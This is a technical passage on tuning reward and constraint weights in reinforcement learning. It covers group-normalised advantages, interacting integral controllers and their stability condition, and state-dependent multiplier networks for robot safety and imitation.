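Like GRPO, LACONIC and LEASH compute each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the weight λ. Suppose four responses are all correct, two are within budget, and two have a length cost of 0.5. At λ = 1, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. At λ = 0.01, they are 1, 1, 0.995 and 0.995. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases.

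When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, any positive weight has the same full effect. Changing the weight has a gradual effect only in groups that mix correct and wrong answers. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so the controller loses precision.

Normalising each reward separately, before applying the weights, avoids this. In the example, the correctness term is the same for all four responses, so it contributes nothing, and the length penalty becomes +λ or −λ. Doubling λ now doubles the penalty, as long as the code does not normalise the sum again. Separate normalisation also removes the units, so a reward that ranges from 0 to 100 has no more influence than one that ranges from 0 to 1. Stooke and colleagues' gradient balancing has a similar purpose.

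However, normalisation alone cannot hold length at a set point. Two responses of 900 and 1,100 tokens get the same normalised penalties as two of 9,000 and 11,000, so a fixed weight keeps pushing towards shorter answers with the same strength, however short they already are. Normalisation also exaggerates tiny differences, because responses of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get those same penalties too. An engineer who wants to balance the terms' influence and also reach a definite length can normalise the terms separately and let a controller use the raw token count to set the length term's weight.

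### How two loops interact

Weights on different terms all act on the same policy, so changing one weight usually moves several quantities. Suppose that each of two weights lowers its own quantity by 1 per unit and the other quantity by a. The errors are

$$e_1 = b_1 - \lambda_1 - a\lambda_2, \qquad e_2 = b_2 - a\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$$

where b₁ and b₂ are the errors when both weights are zero. If the policy responds at once and both loops use integral control with the same gain K, each update multiplies the sum of the errors by 1 − K(1 + a) and their difference by 1 − K(1 − a).

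At a = 0.8, the sum of the two errors decays at a rate of 1.8K and their difference at 0.2K. With K = 0.1, the sum halves in about 3.5 updates and the difference in about 34. When both quantities are too high, adjusting each weight also reduces the other error, so both errors shrink quickly. When one is too high and the other too low, the effects of raising one weight and lowering the other nearly cancel, so the errors shrink slowly. Raising the gain makes the difference decay faster, but above K = 1.1 the sum oscillates with growing swings.

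At a = 1.2, the difference grows by 2% per update and doubles about every 35 updates. Suppose quantity 1 is slightly too high and quantity 2 slightly too low. The controllers raise λ₁ and lower λ₂ by the same amount. But each quantity responds more strongly to the other's weight than to its own, so quantity 1 rises further and quantity 2 falls further. The weights drift apart without limit, although each loop would work well on its own.

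A floor of zero on the weights eventually stops the drift. If b₁ and b₂ are both 2.2, setting both weights to 1 would bring both quantities exactly to their limits. Instead, one weight falls to zero and the other rises to 2.2, which leaves one quantity at its limit and the other 0.44 below. Small random differences early in training determine which quantity ends up at its limit.

### Why learned measurements allow the drift

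With exact gradients on a convex problem, and weights that change slowly, the policy reaches the best trade-off for each pair of weights. The earlier proof that a larger weight cannot raise its own cost then extends to two weights. If the weights change by Δλ₁ and Δλ₂ and the costs change by ΔC₁ and ΔC₂, the result is

$$\Delta\lambda_1\,\Delta C_1 + \Delta\lambda_2\,\Delta C_2 \le 0$$

Suppose λ₁ rises by 1 and λ₂ falls by 1. At a = 0.8, the costs change by −0.2 and +0.2, so the left side is −0.4, which is allowed. At a = 1.2, the costs change by +0.2 and −0.2, so the left side is +0.4. This is impossible because swapping the policy's choices at the two weight settings would then give a better result.

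Real training can break both assumptions of the earlier proof, one of which is that training fully optimises the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues note that their constrained problem would be convex if training could directly choose how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action. But training adjusts the policy itself, and the problem is not convex in the policy.

With learned measurements, a controller may also measure something other than what its weight penalises. Suppose one cost model is meant to penalise threats and another insults, and the controllers use people's counts of each in a sample of responses. If the threat model reacts more strongly to insults than to threats, and the insult model reacts more strongly to threats than to insults, then raising either weight reduces the wrong behaviour more than the intended one, which is the case a = 1.2. If the controllers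 used the cost models' own scores instead, each would measure what its weight penalises, but they would hold the wrong quantities at their set points.

An engineer can check for this before starting the loops. Starting from one checkpoint, train a copy with the current weights, another with λ₁ slightly higher, and another with λ₂ slightly higher. If m_ij is the reduction in quantity i per unit of weight j, and each weight lowers its own quantity, slow integral loops are stable when

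$$m_{11}m_{22} > m_{12}m_{21}$$

If this condition fails, no positive gains will stabilise the two loops. Letting error 1 drive λ₂ and error 2 drive λ₁ would stabilise the example with a = 1.2, but repairing the cost models is better. When the condition holds only narrowly, the controller can combine the errors so that both directions decay at the same rate. At a = 0.8, this multiplies both the correction to the difference and the noise in the difference by 5, relative to separate loops with the same gain.

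Quantities can also conflict, in which case a is negative and increasing the weight on one quantity raises the other. At a = −0.8, correction is slowest when both quantities are over their limits, and both weights then have to become large. At a = −1, a policy usually cannot meet both limits, so both weights keep growing (windup).

### Weights that vary by situation

A single weight applies the same penalty in every state, which can make a robot too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near a hazard. A *multiplier network* takes the current state and outputs a weight for it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such networks oscillate even more than single weights.

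A network generalises, so raising the weight at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, training contains fewer examples of it. The network may then also lower the weight there while the hazard is still dangerous, and the policy returns to it.

Generalisation makes the problem of interacting loops worse. Suppose two neighbouring states have a = 0.8, and an update at one also changes the network's output at the other by 0.8 times as much. The sum of the errors then decays at 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 times the gain, and the difference decays at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 times the gain. Generalisation has therefore raised the ratio of the two decay rates from 9 to 81.

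Zhang and colleagues change the update in two ways. They add a squared penalty on violations, which supplies the same kind of damping as proportional control. They also compute a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho\, F(x)\big)$$

where F(x) measures how far the policy violates the constraint from state x onwards and ρ is the penalty coefficient. The network then learns to match these targets by ordinary supervised training. If it matches them exactly, an update at one state no longer spills over to its neighbour, and the ratio in the example returns to 9.

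They report better safety and reward than existing methods, with steadier training. In their tests, an earlier method that used the squared penalty without the supervised targets did little to reduce oscillation, which suggests that the targets matter. The choice of F also matters. One of their examples, the discounted number of future violations, can never be negative, so the target is never below the current weight, and a weight that overshoots would stay too high. A measure that becomes negative in safe states avoids this.

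*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiplier network for imitation. People take over a robot arm when it needs help, and the weight sets how closely the robot should copy them in each state. The set point also varies by state, because the robot's action may differ from the average human action by at most κσ, where σ is the spread of the human actions in that state and κ is a constant.

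For example, people picked up a decorative knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied when they had to place it precisely. Suppose κ is 2 and the spread is 0.01 for picking up the knot and 0.1 for placing it, so the limits are 0.02 and 0.2. A deviation of 0.05 exceeds the limit when the robot picks up the knot, so the weight on imitation rises. The same deviation is well within the limit when the robot places the knot, so the weight falls and the robot can look for a better movement than the human one.

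The robot reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that HIL-SERL, a leading method, needed, and it succeeded every time on longer tasks. HIL-SERL has no imitation constraint, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from letting the weight vary by state. A run with the same constraint and a single weight would test that. The limit depends on a learned estimate of human behaviour, which must extrapolate to states where nobody has intervened. If the estimate is too wide there, the weight falls and the robot loses human guidance where it may still need it.
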